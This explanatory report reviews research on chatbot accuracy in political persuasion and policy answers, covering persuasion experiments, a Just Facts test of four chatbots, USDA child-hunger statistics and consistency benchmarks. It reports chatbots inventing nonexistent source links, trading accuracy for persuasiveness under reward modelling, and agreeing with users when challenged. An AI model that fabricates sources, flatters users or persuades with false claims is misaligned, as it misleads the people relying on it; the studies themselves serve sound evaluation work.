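GPT-4o extracted every checkable claim from the models' 668,823 messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), giving a short reason and links to its sources. The average rating was 77. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did.

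The other 19% may include non-factual embellishments that are uncheckable rather than false. A claim that the checker could neither confirm nor refute would presumably score around 50, and a score of exactly 50 counts as inaccurate.

To check the model's ratings, the team hired two professional fact-checkers to assess 198 messages. The model's accuracy scores correlated at 0.69 with one fact-checker's scores and at 0.84 with the other's. The fact-checkers' scores correlated with each other at 0.67, so the model's scores agreed with each fact-checker's at least as well as the fact-checkers' scores agreed with each other.

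These correlations support comparisons between conditions more than they support the 19% figure. A checker that scored every claim 15 points too low would have the same correlations but would put many more claims below 50. The team doesn't report how often the fact-checkers and the model put a claim on different sides of 50. All 198 messages came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The team also selected them to cover the range of accuracy evenly, which makes a high correlation more likely.

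The results for individual models also depend on how conversations are weighted. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the share of accurate claims in each conversation and then averaged the conversations, leaving out those with no claims. A conversation with two claims therefore counts as much as one with thirty. Since conversations with more claims tended to be less accurate, this method makes the models look slightly more accurate than counting every claim equally would. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the published rate of inaccurate claims is about 24%, and weighting by the number of claims would raise it to roughly 26% or 27%.

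### Results by model

The table gives the share of inaccurate claims for some of the models, without extra training for persuasion. A dash means the model was not in that study.

| Model | Study 1 (December 2024 to January 2025) | Study 2 (March to April 2025) | Study 3 (April to May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 59.7% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 28.8% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.3% | 22.9% | – |
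| GPT-3.5 | – | 17.3% | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 14.7% | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | – | – | 23.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | – | 30.3% | 19.0% |
| Grok-3 | – | – | 31.2% |

Among the open models that the team prepared for conversation in the same way, larger ones were more accurate. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain in accuracy of about five percentage points. The commercial models didn't follow this pattern. Grok-3, probably the largest model in the study, was about as inaccurate as Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

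GPT-4.5's result in Study 2 attracted particular attention because its share of inaccurate claims was 13 percentage points higher than that of GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older. GPT-4.5's share was much lower in Study 3, at 19.0%. Comparing that figure with GPT-3.5's 17.3% is misleading, because GPT-3.5 was tested only in Study 2 and scores were generally better in Study 3. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was tested in both studies, and its share of inaccurate claims was nine points lower in Study 3.

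Both studies used the same set of issues, so the cause must be something else, perhaps the models or the checker. GPT-4.5 trailed that version of GPT-4o by ten points in Study 2 and by eight in Study 3. It therefore does seem weaker than other OpenAI models, but the 30% figure is less reliable.

GPT-4.5 was also more persuasive than GPT-3.5, moving opinions by 11.4 points versus 8.4 on the 100-point scale in Study 2.

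### Loading an argument with facts

The information prompt was the most persuasive of the eight strategies. Across the studies, it moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. It also lowered accuracy in every commercial model for which the team reports the comparison. In each table cell, the first number is the average for all the other prompts and the second is for the information prompt.

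| Model | Claims per conversation | Inaccurate claims | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), Study 2 | 2.8 → 11.6 | 18% → 27% | 8.2 → 9.9 |
| GPT-4.5, Study 2 | 8.0 → 21.2 | 30% → 44% | 11.0 → 14.7 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), Study 3 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 10% → 16% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), Study 3 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 22% → 38% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5, Study 3 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 18% → 28% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
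| Grok-3, Study 3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 27% → 55% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

The number of inaccurate claims rose much faster than the error rate. With the other prompts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 2 inaccurate claims per conversation (22% of 9.4 claims). With the information prompt, it made between 10 and 11 (38% of 27.8 claims). If the error rate had stayed at 22%, the extra claims would have raised the total to about 6, so the greater number of claims and the higher error rate each account for roughly half of the increase.

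Grok-3 had the largest drop in accuracy. When asked for many facts, it made more inaccurate claims than accurate ones. It also made the most claims of any model in the table, but changed opinions less than GPT-4.5, which made far fewer.

The experiment doesn't show why asking for "high-quality" facts made the claims less accurate. The model may run out of reliable material, as it may in other long answers. Asking for evidence may also lead it to make more specific claims, which are harder to get right. For example, "rents in Leeds rose by 31% between 2019 and 2023" is more likely to be wrong than "rents have risen in most cities". Some of the extra material in the verbose answers about government rules may have been repetition, but here the share of inaccurate claims rose along with the total number of claims.

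### Training models to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to be more persuasive, using two methods with very different effects on accuracy.

In reward modelling, a version of GPT-4o learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This process does not reward accuracy. With two Llama models, it increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 points, the number of claims per conversation by 1.15 and the share of inaccurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

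Supervised fine-tuning trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. This also added claims (0.42 per conversation), but it lowered the share of inaccurate ones by 4.9 percentage points and had no clear effect on persuasion. A model can therefore make more claims without becoming less accurate. Accuracy may have improved because many of the imitated conversations came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than Llama.

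OpenAI's changes had a larger effect than either method. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of inaccurate claims was 12.5 percentage points higher. The two versions are probably about the same size, so the difference presumably comes from what OpenAI did after the model's initial training. Outsiders can't tell which of the company's changes was responsible.

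The paper's abstract slightly overstates the findings when it says that the methods that made models more persuasive also "systematically decreased factual accuracy". In Study 3, reward modelling made the commercial models slightly more persuasive (by 0.8 points), but its effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. It also added only about a third of a claim per conversation, which fits the idea that accuracy falls mainly when models make many more claims.

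To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, the team looked for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personal information about the participant. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They also produced 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. (The 16% is lower than the overall 19% probably because this analysis left out the round with the smallest and least accurate models.) A participant in one of these conversations would therefore have read nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

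### Do false claims make a model more persuasive?

The team assigned models, prompts and training methods at random, so it can conclude that the information prompt itself lowered accuracy and increased persuasion. It can't be as sure that the extra claims caused the increase in persuasion, because it didn't randomise the number of claims separately. A prompt that asks for facts may also change the model's tone or its choice of arguments. Across the eight prompts, the number of claims correlated with persuasion at 0.77, but the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

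False claims might themselves be persuasive, because a model can invent a statistic that fits its argument exactly, or they might be a by-product of making many claims and add nothing to the persuasive effect.

The team tested this by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points and lowered persuasion by 0.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The result favours the by-product explanation, but the test was weak because the instruction had so little effect on accuracy. Only 27% of Llama's claims were inaccurate under this instruction, compared with 44% of GPT-4.5's in the same study when it was told to provide high-quality facts. Either Llama mostly did not follow the instruction or the checker missed many of its fabrications.

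A statistical comparison of all the conditions also suggests that false claims were a by-product. In Study 3, each additional claim was associated with 0.31 more points of persuasion if it was accurate, but only about 0.01 if it was inaccurate. No study found that inaccurate claims gave an advantage after accounting for the total number of claims. These are associations between averages, so they can't show what would have happened if a model had kept its argument and removed only the false statements.

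If the by-product explanation is right, a campaign would neither lose nor gain much by checking its chatbot's claims. The participants couldn't easily tell which claims were false, and the training method that rewarded persuasion didn't penalise errors.

### Candidates on the right and left

Lin and colleagues' companion study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), used chatbots to argue for candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the left-leaning one.

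The researchers suggest that the models reproduce a pattern in their training text. Earlier research on social media found that users on the right share more inaccurate information than users on the left, and a model that imitates arguments for a right-leaning candidate may repeat similar inaccurate claims.

A politically biased fact-checker could produce a similar result, so the team also used politically balanced groups of ordinary people to validate the finding. This makes bias in the checker less likely but doesn't rule it out, since laypeople can struggle to judge technical claims. The three elections also had very few candidates, so the difference may partly reflect what those particular politicians had said and done. The finding also doesn't show that models make more errors when someone asks a neutral question about a right-leaning party.

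Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots were less persuasive when they weren't allowed to use facts and evidence. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out that such a ban could make a model worse at conversation in general, so the drop in persuasion may overstate how much facts matter.

### Newer models respond differently

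Chen and colleagues tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. The models argued about raising the US minimum wage to $15 and about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Half the conversations used Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt or a version of it, and the others used a plain instruction to persuade.

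The information prompt had no overall advantage, but its effect varied between models. The table shows how much each model in the November test increased the share of people who took its side.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 points | 20 points |
| GPT-5 | 20 points | 11 points |
| Gemini 3 | 16 points | 14 points |
| Grok 4 | 10 points | 14 points |

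The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the margins of error. GPT-5's loss is more credible because GPT-4.1 was also less persuasive with the information prompt in August, when its effect fell from 17 points to 13.

Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 rate how much each conversation used each of ten techniques. Citing sources, evidence and numbers had almost no association with changes in opinion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. The models didn't use these techniques at random, so people who were already changing their minds may have received more suggestions to act.

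These results weaken the idea that a persuasive chatbot has to overwhelm people with claims. A campaign using GPT-5 would have done better with the plain prompt, which led the model to use fewer numbers and more moral appeals. However, the experiments measured persuasion rather than accuracy, so they don't show whether newer models still make more errors when prompted for facts. They also covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the British study.

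### Learning about politics from a chatbot

If people routinely learned falsehoods from chatbots, their political knowledge should suffer. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who were looking for information.

An initial survey of 2,499 UK adults, conducted just after the July 2024 general election, found that 32% of chatbot users had asked one about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks, equivalent to about 13% of all eligible voters. When people were asked separately where they had got their political information, only 9% named chatbots. Of those who had used chatbots for politics, 87% considered them accurate, which measures trust rather than accuracy.

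In the main experiment, 1,147 people each researched two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the others used a search engine. Everyone rated their agreement with eight true statements and eight false ones before and after the research. The two subjects each person had not researched served as a comparison.

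Doing research made people more likely to believe the true statements and less likely to believe the false ones, whichever tool they used. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the others.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search were equally effective. Their experiment found no sign that chatbots were worse, but it doesn't quite establish that the two were equal. They had decided in advance that a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 on their statistical scale would be negligible. The estimated difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They take it as support that this interval covers the whole negligible range, but the usual test for equivalence requires the interval to lie entirely inside that range. The true gap between chatbots and search could be as large as 0.13, which is half the average benefit of doing research (0.26 on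 the same scale).

In a second experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed some versions of GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen view or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction measurably changed what people learned. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' findings, because the two teams measured different things. Luettgau and colleagues tested beliefs about 16 statements chosen in advance, so a chatbot could make several false claims about other aspects of immigration without affecting any of those beliefs. Their results also don't show how many of the chatbots' claims were wrong.

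The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, notes that the study covered one country, one election, a few models and short sessions. The chatbots also generally lacked web search, and many search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so both the chatbots and the search engines would be different in a similar comparison today.

### Do the error rates apply to neutral questions?

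The 19% rate of inaccurate claims comes from models instructed to take one side, and most people who discuss politics with a chatbot are not using such a model. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seeking information, writing and processing documents account for 89.5% of users' turns in political conversations. It would be wrong to apply the 19% rate to an answer about how a tax works, for example.

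Measuring how the instruction to persuade affects accuracy would require the same models to answer neutral questions about the same issues, with the same checker rating the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used non-political subjects for their control conversations and checked only the claims in the persuasive ones, so the effect is unknown even for the models they tested.

Results from other studies can't fill the gap. In Forum AI's test, between 0.85% and 4.3% of the claims in news answers were false, far below the 19% in the persuasion experiments. But the models Forum AI tested were about a year newer and had web search, and its test counted doubtful claims as true. Any of these differences could explain much of why the rates were lower.

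The effect of asking for more facts is more likely to carry over to ordinary use than the rate itself. The information prompt is similar to an ordinary request such as "give me all the evidence that rent control works". A student preparing for a debate might ask for that, and so might an official who needs arguments for a policy the minister has already chosen. Such a request favours one side and encourages a long list, so the answer may well include weaker claims towards the end.

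Requests for persuasive writing, such as a speech or a letter to a newspaper, may carry a similar risk. The chatbot isn't trying to persuade the user, but the user often wants a one-sided text with impressive figures. The audience may never learn that a model supplied those figures, and only the user can check them before the text is delivered or published.

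## Policy questions on which the answer key is disputed

An error rate depends on an answer key, and people disagree about the key for many policy questions. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking AIs what a party has said rather than whether the party is right, or by having experts agree on standards first, as Forum AI did. In a test published in August 2026, the American research institute Just Facts instead wrote its own key to 100 politically charged questions and put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude. By that key, 74 of the 400 answers were false.

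James Agresti described the test in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance*. He is the president of Just Facts, an institute that says it publishes rigorously documented facts about public policy. AllSides' *Just Facts*, a profile by a company that rates the political leanings of media, places the institute in the centre but its founders on the right. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Just Facts* rates the institute right of centre and gives it a mixed grade for accuracy, citing unbalanced fact checks and a few failed ones. These ratings are a reason to look closely at the choice of questions, though they don't show that any answer in the key is wrong.

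### How the test worked

Just Facts designed each multiple-choice question to draw out a falsehood common on one side of politics. One question was whether the US spends more per school pupil than any other nation, as President Trump has said. The answer in the key is no, because the US ranked fifth among 36 developed nations in 2020. Another was whether government funding per college student, adjusted for inflation, has risen or fallen since 2000. The answer in the key is that it has risen by 31%. Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had said it fell, but they counted only state and local money.

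Just Facts wrote an analysis plan before the test and later published the questions, the answers and its documentation. It used paid versions of the chatbots through new accounts so that earlier conversations couldn't affect their answers. It also asked each chatbot to list the web addresses of its sources.

| Chatbot | Correct on right-wing falsehoods | Correct on left-wing falsehoods | Valid sources |
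|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus 5.5 | 94% | 75% | 57% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 91% | 76% | 49% |
| SuperGrok 4.3 | 73% | 84% | 32% |
| Claude Pro Opus 4.7 | 91% | 81% | 44% |

Grok did worse on right-wing falsehoods, and the other three did worse on left-wing ones. Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant, so the other gaps could be due to chance.

The chatbots' sources were much worse than their answers. Of the 419 sources they listed, 104 were pages that didn't exist, and 86 of those had left no trace of ever existing. Another 77 didn't answer the question, 18 had nothing to do with the subject, 15 said the opposite of the chatbot's answer, and Just Facts considered 13 demonstrably false. The remaining 46% were valid. Most of this count doesn't depend on anyone's politics, since any reader can check whether a link works. Accepting all 13 sources that Just Facts considered false would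 raise the valid share only to 49%.

The correct answers are harder to interpret. Many of the questions came from an online quiz that Just Facts runs, so the chatbots may have found the answer key. ChatGPT and Grok mentioned Just Facts in the text they displayed while working, and Grok and Claude cited it as a source. Matching the key is weaker evidence of accuracy if a chatbot got its answer from Just Facts, which wrote the key.

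### Seven measures of child hunger

One question asked in what share of US households with children at least one child goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The options were "less than 1%", "about 5%" and "about 10%". According to the key, the correct answer is less than 1%, because the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) puts the share at 0.19%. All four chatbots chose that answer, so this question contributed none of the 74 errors. It is still a good test of the key because the official data are public.

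The data come from a survey that the Census Bureau ran every December for USDA. In 2024 it covered 32,719 households, and one adult in each answered questions about the whole household, such as whether they had worried about running out of food or whether the children had skipped meals because there wasn't enough money. Households that reported three or more such problems counted as "food insecure". A more severe category, "very low food security among children", covered households where children had at times been hungry, skipped a meal or gone a whole day without eating.

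USDA calculates the daily figure from answers about the previous 30 days. In 2024, 0.81% of households with children said that a child had been hungry in that period, on an average of 7.6 days:

0.81% × 7.6 / 30 ≈ 0.21%

Other measures from the same survey give very different results. The table combines figures from the main report, *Household Food Security in the United States in 2024*, and the *Statistical Supplement to Household Food Security in the United States in 2024* (both Rabbitt, Reed-Jones and colleagues, 2025), and from USDA's *In 2024, 18.4 percent of households with children were affected*.

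| What the household reported | Period | Share of households with children, 2024 | Nearest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child was hungry | Average day | 0.21% | Less than 1% |
| A child was hungry | Past 30 days | 0.81% | Less than 1% |
| Very low food security among children | Year | 0.9% | Less than 1% |
| A child was hungry | Year | 1.2% | Less than 1%, but slightly too high for it |
| Children were not eating enough | Year | 4.3% | About 5% |
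| Food insecurity among children | Year | 9.1% | About 10% |
| Food insecurity among adults or children | Year | 18.4% | None |

Each of the three options is therefore close to an official figure. The figure also depends on which population is counted. About 14.1 million children, or 19.5% of all children, lived in food-insecure households in 2024, but in nearly half of those cases only the adults were food insecure. Only 1.0% of all children, and 4.4% of children below the poverty line, lived in households with very low food security among children.

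The 0.19% is hard to trace because Agresti gives no year for it. The daily figure for child hunger was 0.16% in USDA's *Statistical Supplement to Household Food Security in the United States in 2022*, 0.29% in the 2023 supplement and 0.21% in 2024. In the 2022 table, 0.19% is the share of households in which adults went a whole day without eating. Just Facts may have read the wrong row or used an earlier year. All of these figures are below 1%, so the key's answer doesn't change.

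### The case for the key and the case against it

Just Facts has a strong case on the question as worded. The question specifies households, an average day and actual hunger, and the survey included direct questions about hunger. The estimate is rough. The survey must have included about 9,000 households with children, of which only about 70 can have reported a hungry child in the past 30 days. It also missed homeless families and took place in winter, although food insecurity is somewhat more common in summer, when fewer children get school meals. But the true figure would have to be nearly five times the estimate to reach 1%, and these problems are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

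The key also corrects a real confusion between food insecurity and hunger. In November 2025 a CNN presenter said that one in five American children was "experiencing hunger right now", according to *Cornish's Bogus Claim on CNN*, an article from the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters. *Child hunger keeps kids from reaching their full potential*, from the charity Feeding America, similarly says that one in five children don't have enough to eat. Both figures match the share of children in food-insecure households, but many of those children had enough to eat all year. Agresti pointed out in an earlier article, Blaze Media's *Just Facts*, that until 2006 USDA called the milder category of food insecurity "food insecure without hunger". In a poll he cites there, only 9% of voters knew that the daily figure was below 1%, and 56% thought it was above 10%.

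The case against the key is mainly about the question, which measures hardship on an average day and so makes intermittent hardship look rare. A child who goes hungry for a week every winter has experienced hunger by most people's standards, but adds very little to a daily average. In his earlier article, Agresti accused the website ThinkProgress of exaggerating child hunger by about 8,000% when it said that more than a fifth of children were going hungry. He compared the 21.6% of children who lived in food-insecure households during 2012 with the 0.25% of households that had a hungry child on an average day. In 1.5% of households, a child went hungry at some point that year, so the choice of period alone accounts for a factor of six. The remaining factor of about 14 comes mostly from equating food insecurity with hunger.

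Some campaigners also say that surveys cannot count hungry children. No Kid Hungry relies on food insecurity instead because, it says, "Hunger is not something we can measure; it's something we experience." That goes too far, since people can report whether their children were hungry. A fairer point is that food insecurity is a hardship too, even when parents go without so that their children can eat.

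The answer key is therefore correct for the question asked, but it doesn't settle how serious child hunger is. A chatbot that answered "less than 1%" to a general question about child hunger would be accurate but would leave out most of what the survey found.

There may be no newer figures to update the key. *Thankfully, Hunger in the US Remains Rare* (2026), a commentary from the conservative think tank AEI, says USDA has ended the survey, partly because people were confusing food insecurity with hunger. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) argues that ending the report will hide the effects of cuts to food aid.

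### Conflicting studies, causes and selective facts

Careful wording can often resolve disputes over definitions, which are common in policy. The college funding question has a clear answer once it specifies that "government" includes the federal government. Wording helps less when studies conflict, because whoever writes the key must decide which kind of evidence to accept.

Just Facts asked whether the total death rate in the main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines was higher among people who took the vaccine or the placebo. Claude answered "Vaccine". The key's answer is "About the same", because the rate was only about 0.1% in both groups, and the 13% higher rate in the vaccine group was not statistically significant. The key's answer is better than Claude's but still a little too strong, because with so few deaths the trials couldn't rule out a moderate difference in either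 direction.

When Just Facts asked a follow-up question, Claude added that "overwhelming real-world evidence" had later reversed the finding. Agresti calls this false, because observational studies can miss other differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. "Reversed" is an embellishment, since there was no significant finding to reverse. But a true-or-false key can't settle how much weight observational studies should get beside a trial with very few deaths, which is a question of method. Claude gave in when Just Facts challenged it, but that proves little because, as Agresti himself notes, chatbots tend to agree with their users.

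Causal claims are harder still. According to AEI, the low rate of severe food insecurity among children "undoubtedly stems from" federal food programmes. That may well be true, but the USDA report explicitly doesn't analyse causes. A careless reader could even take its figures to suggest the opposite. Among low-income households, 57.6% of those that received free groceries from food banks and similar places were food insecure, compared with 25.9% of those that didn't. The obvious explanation is that people go to food banks because they are short of food. A chatbot that quoted the two percentages without this explanation could mislead its user, even though both figures match the source.

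An answer can also mislead through the facts it selects. Suppose someone asks whether the US does enough about hunger. One answer says that 14 million children live in food-insecure households and that a temporary increase in food stamps expired in 2013. Another says that a child goes hungry in 0.21% of households on an average day and that federal food spending rose by more than 70% between 2007 and 2013, after adjusting for inflation and population. Every claim has a source, but the two answers would give readers opposite impressions.

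### How the choice of questions tilts a result

If each of the 100 questions in the Just Facts test targeted either the left or the right, the only split that produces all eight of the test's percentages is 67 questions about left-wing falsehoods and 33 about right-wing ones. This split also gives the published total of 74 wrong answers, of which 57 were on questions about the left.

A different mix of questions would have changed the chatbots' overall results. The last column of the table shows what the results would have been with 67 questions about the right and 33 about the left, if each chatbot's error rate on each kind of question had stayed the same.

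| Chatbot | Wrong answers in the actual test | Expected wrong answers with the mix reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19 | 12 |
| Gemini | 19 | 14 |
| Grok | 20 | 24 |
| Claude | 16 | 12 |

In the actual test, the four chatbots made similar numbers of errors. If the mix of left-wing and right-wing falsehoods had been reversed, Grok would have been the worst, with about twice as many errors as ChatGPT or Claude. Agresti writes that Grok, unlike the others, gave more falsehoods from the right than from the left. That is true of its error rates, but it gave 9 wrong answers about right-wing falsehoods and 11 about left-wing ones.

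Just Facts reported scores for each side separately, which removes the effect of the mix of questions but doesn't make the two sets equally hard. ChatGPT's scores of 94% on right-wing falsehoods and 75% on left-wing ones would show a left-wing bias only if an unbiased model would find both sets equally difficult, and nobody has such a model to test. Just Facts may know more obscure facts that embarrass the left. Comparisons between chatbots are more reliable because they all answered the same questions. Grok scored higher than the other three on left-wing falsehoods and much lower on right-wing ones, so its errors leaned further right than theirs, but the test can't show which of the four, if any, is politically neutral.

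One improvement would be to have organisations from both sides each write half the questions and publish only the ones whose answers both sides accept. This would leave out the most disputed questions, but the two sets would be easier to defend.

Questions based on falsehoods also produce different error rates from ordinary ones. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that were spreading online and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. That rate covers only the ten chosen claims, and replacing a few of them could change it considerably. Agresti thinks his own test may instead understate the error rate, because its precise wording probably helped the chatbots find the right answers.

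### A verdict for conflicting evidence

Graders can use more labels than true and false. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) sorts 4,568 claims from fact-checking organisations into four groups: supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last group includes claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. Forum AI and Hackenburg and colleagues could have used extra labels like these for doubtful claims.

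A drawback of the combined label is that it groups honest scientific disagreement with deliberate selection. Child hunger fits neither description well. The figures all come from one survey and don't conflict, so the most useful verdict would be "depends on the definition", followed by the definitions. Someone also has to decide when evidence is mixed enough to count as conflicting. A grader who uses the label too freely would reward chatbots for treating settled questions as open.

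### Checking an answer against its own citations

A grader can also check whether the sources an answer cites support what it says, which doesn't require a view on who is right. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), does this for AI search engines and for "deep research" tools, which read many web pages and write a report. It splits each answer into statements, records which sources each statement cites, and uses a model to judge which of the listed sources support it. On debate questions, it also checks whether the answer presents arguments on both sides and how confident it sounds.

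Citation accuracy, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to, ranged from about 40% to 80% across the systems. Many statements had no support in any of the listed sources. The deep research tools sounded less overconfident than ordinary AI search, but their answers to debate questions were still very one-sided.

These measures come closer to detecting misleading selection than a count of false claims does, but they can be wrong in both directions. An answer that gives equal space to both sides of whether the 2020 US election was stolen would not be one-sided, but it would be badly misleading. An answer that covers both sides of the debate over food stamps can still include strong arguments for one side and weak ones for the other.

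A citation check also passes any claim that its source supports, whether or not the source is right. According to Agresti's earlier article, the fact-checking site PolitiFact once treated food insecurity in Texas as hunger. A chatbot that repeated this with a link would pass the citation check and fail the Just Facts key. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which models cited PolitiFact more than any other source. Nearly 99% of the sources they cited had a "generally credible" rating from NewsGuard, but the overall mix leaned left, which checking sources one at a time would not reveal.

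### Do different users get the same facts?

A chatbot could also choose facts to suit the user, for example by giving the 18.4% figure to a charity worker and the 0.21% figure to someone who wants lower taxes. Both figures are correct, so checking each answer separately would find nothing wrong. *Consistency AI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by comparing the answers that different people would get.

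They asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, including abortion, tariffs and vaccines. They repeated each request 100 times, each time adding a description of a different invented person, with details such as age, education and occupation. The descriptions came from an NVIDIA dataset based on US census patterns. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and compared every pair of answers on the same topic. For two embeddings *u* and *v*, the similarity is:

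similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the size of each list. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. With 100 people, there are 4,950 pairs per topic and 74,250 per model.

Average consistency scores ranged from 0.79 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.91 for Grok-3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both scored 0.88. Across the models, answers were most alike on the leaders of the G7 countries (0.90) and least alike on the job market (0.79). Newer models were not reliably more consistent than older ones. Banyas and colleagues use the average of all the models, 0.8656, as the pass mark, so passing only means that a model was more consistent than the average model they tested.

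The benchmark doesn't check whether the facts are true. A model that told everyone the same five falsehoods would get a perfect score. A lower score also doesn't prove that a model panders to its users. The models ran at their default randomness settings, so the same person might have received different facts on a second try. The scores don't separate this randomness from the effect of the descriptions. A nurse and a welder who ask about the job market may also want different facts.

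Similarity of meaning is also an imperfect measure of agreement. "Unemployment rose" and "unemployment fell" contradict each other, but their embeddings may be close together because they share a subject. Error messages may explain some low scores. DeepSeek Chat-V3 scored only 0.68 on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and 13 of its outputs were error messages.

A stronger version would repeat each question several times without a description of the user, to measure ordinary variation, and then check whether adding political or demographic details increases that variation. It would also compare the claims in the answers, so graders could see whether one group was getting worrying figures and another reassuring ones.

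### The US government's "truth-seeking" requirement

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first is ideological neutrality, under which a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The second is "truth-seeking", under which models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" (quoted in Banyas and colleagues). They should also prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

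The definition's part about uncertainty suits disputed questions better than a true-or-false key does. On the vaccine trials, it would favour an answer saying that the difference in deaths was too small to interpret. But the definition doesn't specify a reference, a test, an acceptable error rate or who decides when reliable information is contradictory. A model could be truthful under this definition if it reported only the daily hunger figure or only the annual food-insecurity figure.

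Banyas and colleagues suggest that factual consistency could indicate reduced ideological bias. It could be one indicator among several, but a model that gave every user the same slanted selection of facts would still score well on it.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on putting the two principles into contracts, and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. It mainly calls for suppliers to provide documentation, such as acceptable-use policies and model descriptions, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. It sets no minimum score for accuracy, so an agency that wants to verify a supplier's claims has to choose its own questions and answer key.

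## Can models judge whether a policy claim is true?

An agency that tests a chatbot on thousands of questions will probably have another model grade the answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Most of the large studies did the same. Llama 3.1 8B graded the answers about gov.uk, GPT-4o rated the claims in the persuasion experiments, and a panel of three models judged the reports of German and Dutch party positions. The published error rates therefore include the judges' mistakes.

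*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on about 21,000 questions about Chinese and American policy. Two graders, drawn at random from four of those 11 models, scored each open-ended answer from 0 to 5. Unless models were barred from grading their own answers, each of the four helped grade about half of its own open-ended answers. Models scored higher on applying policies than on recalling them, but only the application questions included open-ended ones, so lenient grading could explain some of that difference.

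Two other studies directly tested how well models judge accuracy, one using claims about research reports and the other using claims by politicians and social media users.

### RAND's six categories

Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, gave AI systems claims about reports by RAND, the American research institute where they work. The systems had to place each claim in one of six categories. Suppose a report finds that a rent subsidy reduced evictions in two of the three cities that tried it, and quotes officials who disagree about whether it was worth the money. The categories would work roughly like this:

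| Category | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Explicitly true | The subsidy reduced evictions in two cities |
| True by inference | The subsidy didn't work equally well everywhere |
| Partly true | The subsidy reduced evictions in all three cities |
| Divergent positions | The subsidy was worth the money |
| Contradicted | The subsidy had no effect on evictions in any city |
| Unsupported | The subsidy improved school attendance |

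The six categories describe how a claim relates to the report, so the test measures faithfulness to the report rather than factual accuracy. The categories also don't all fit on a scale from true to false, since "divergent positions" and "unsupported" aren't degrees of truth.

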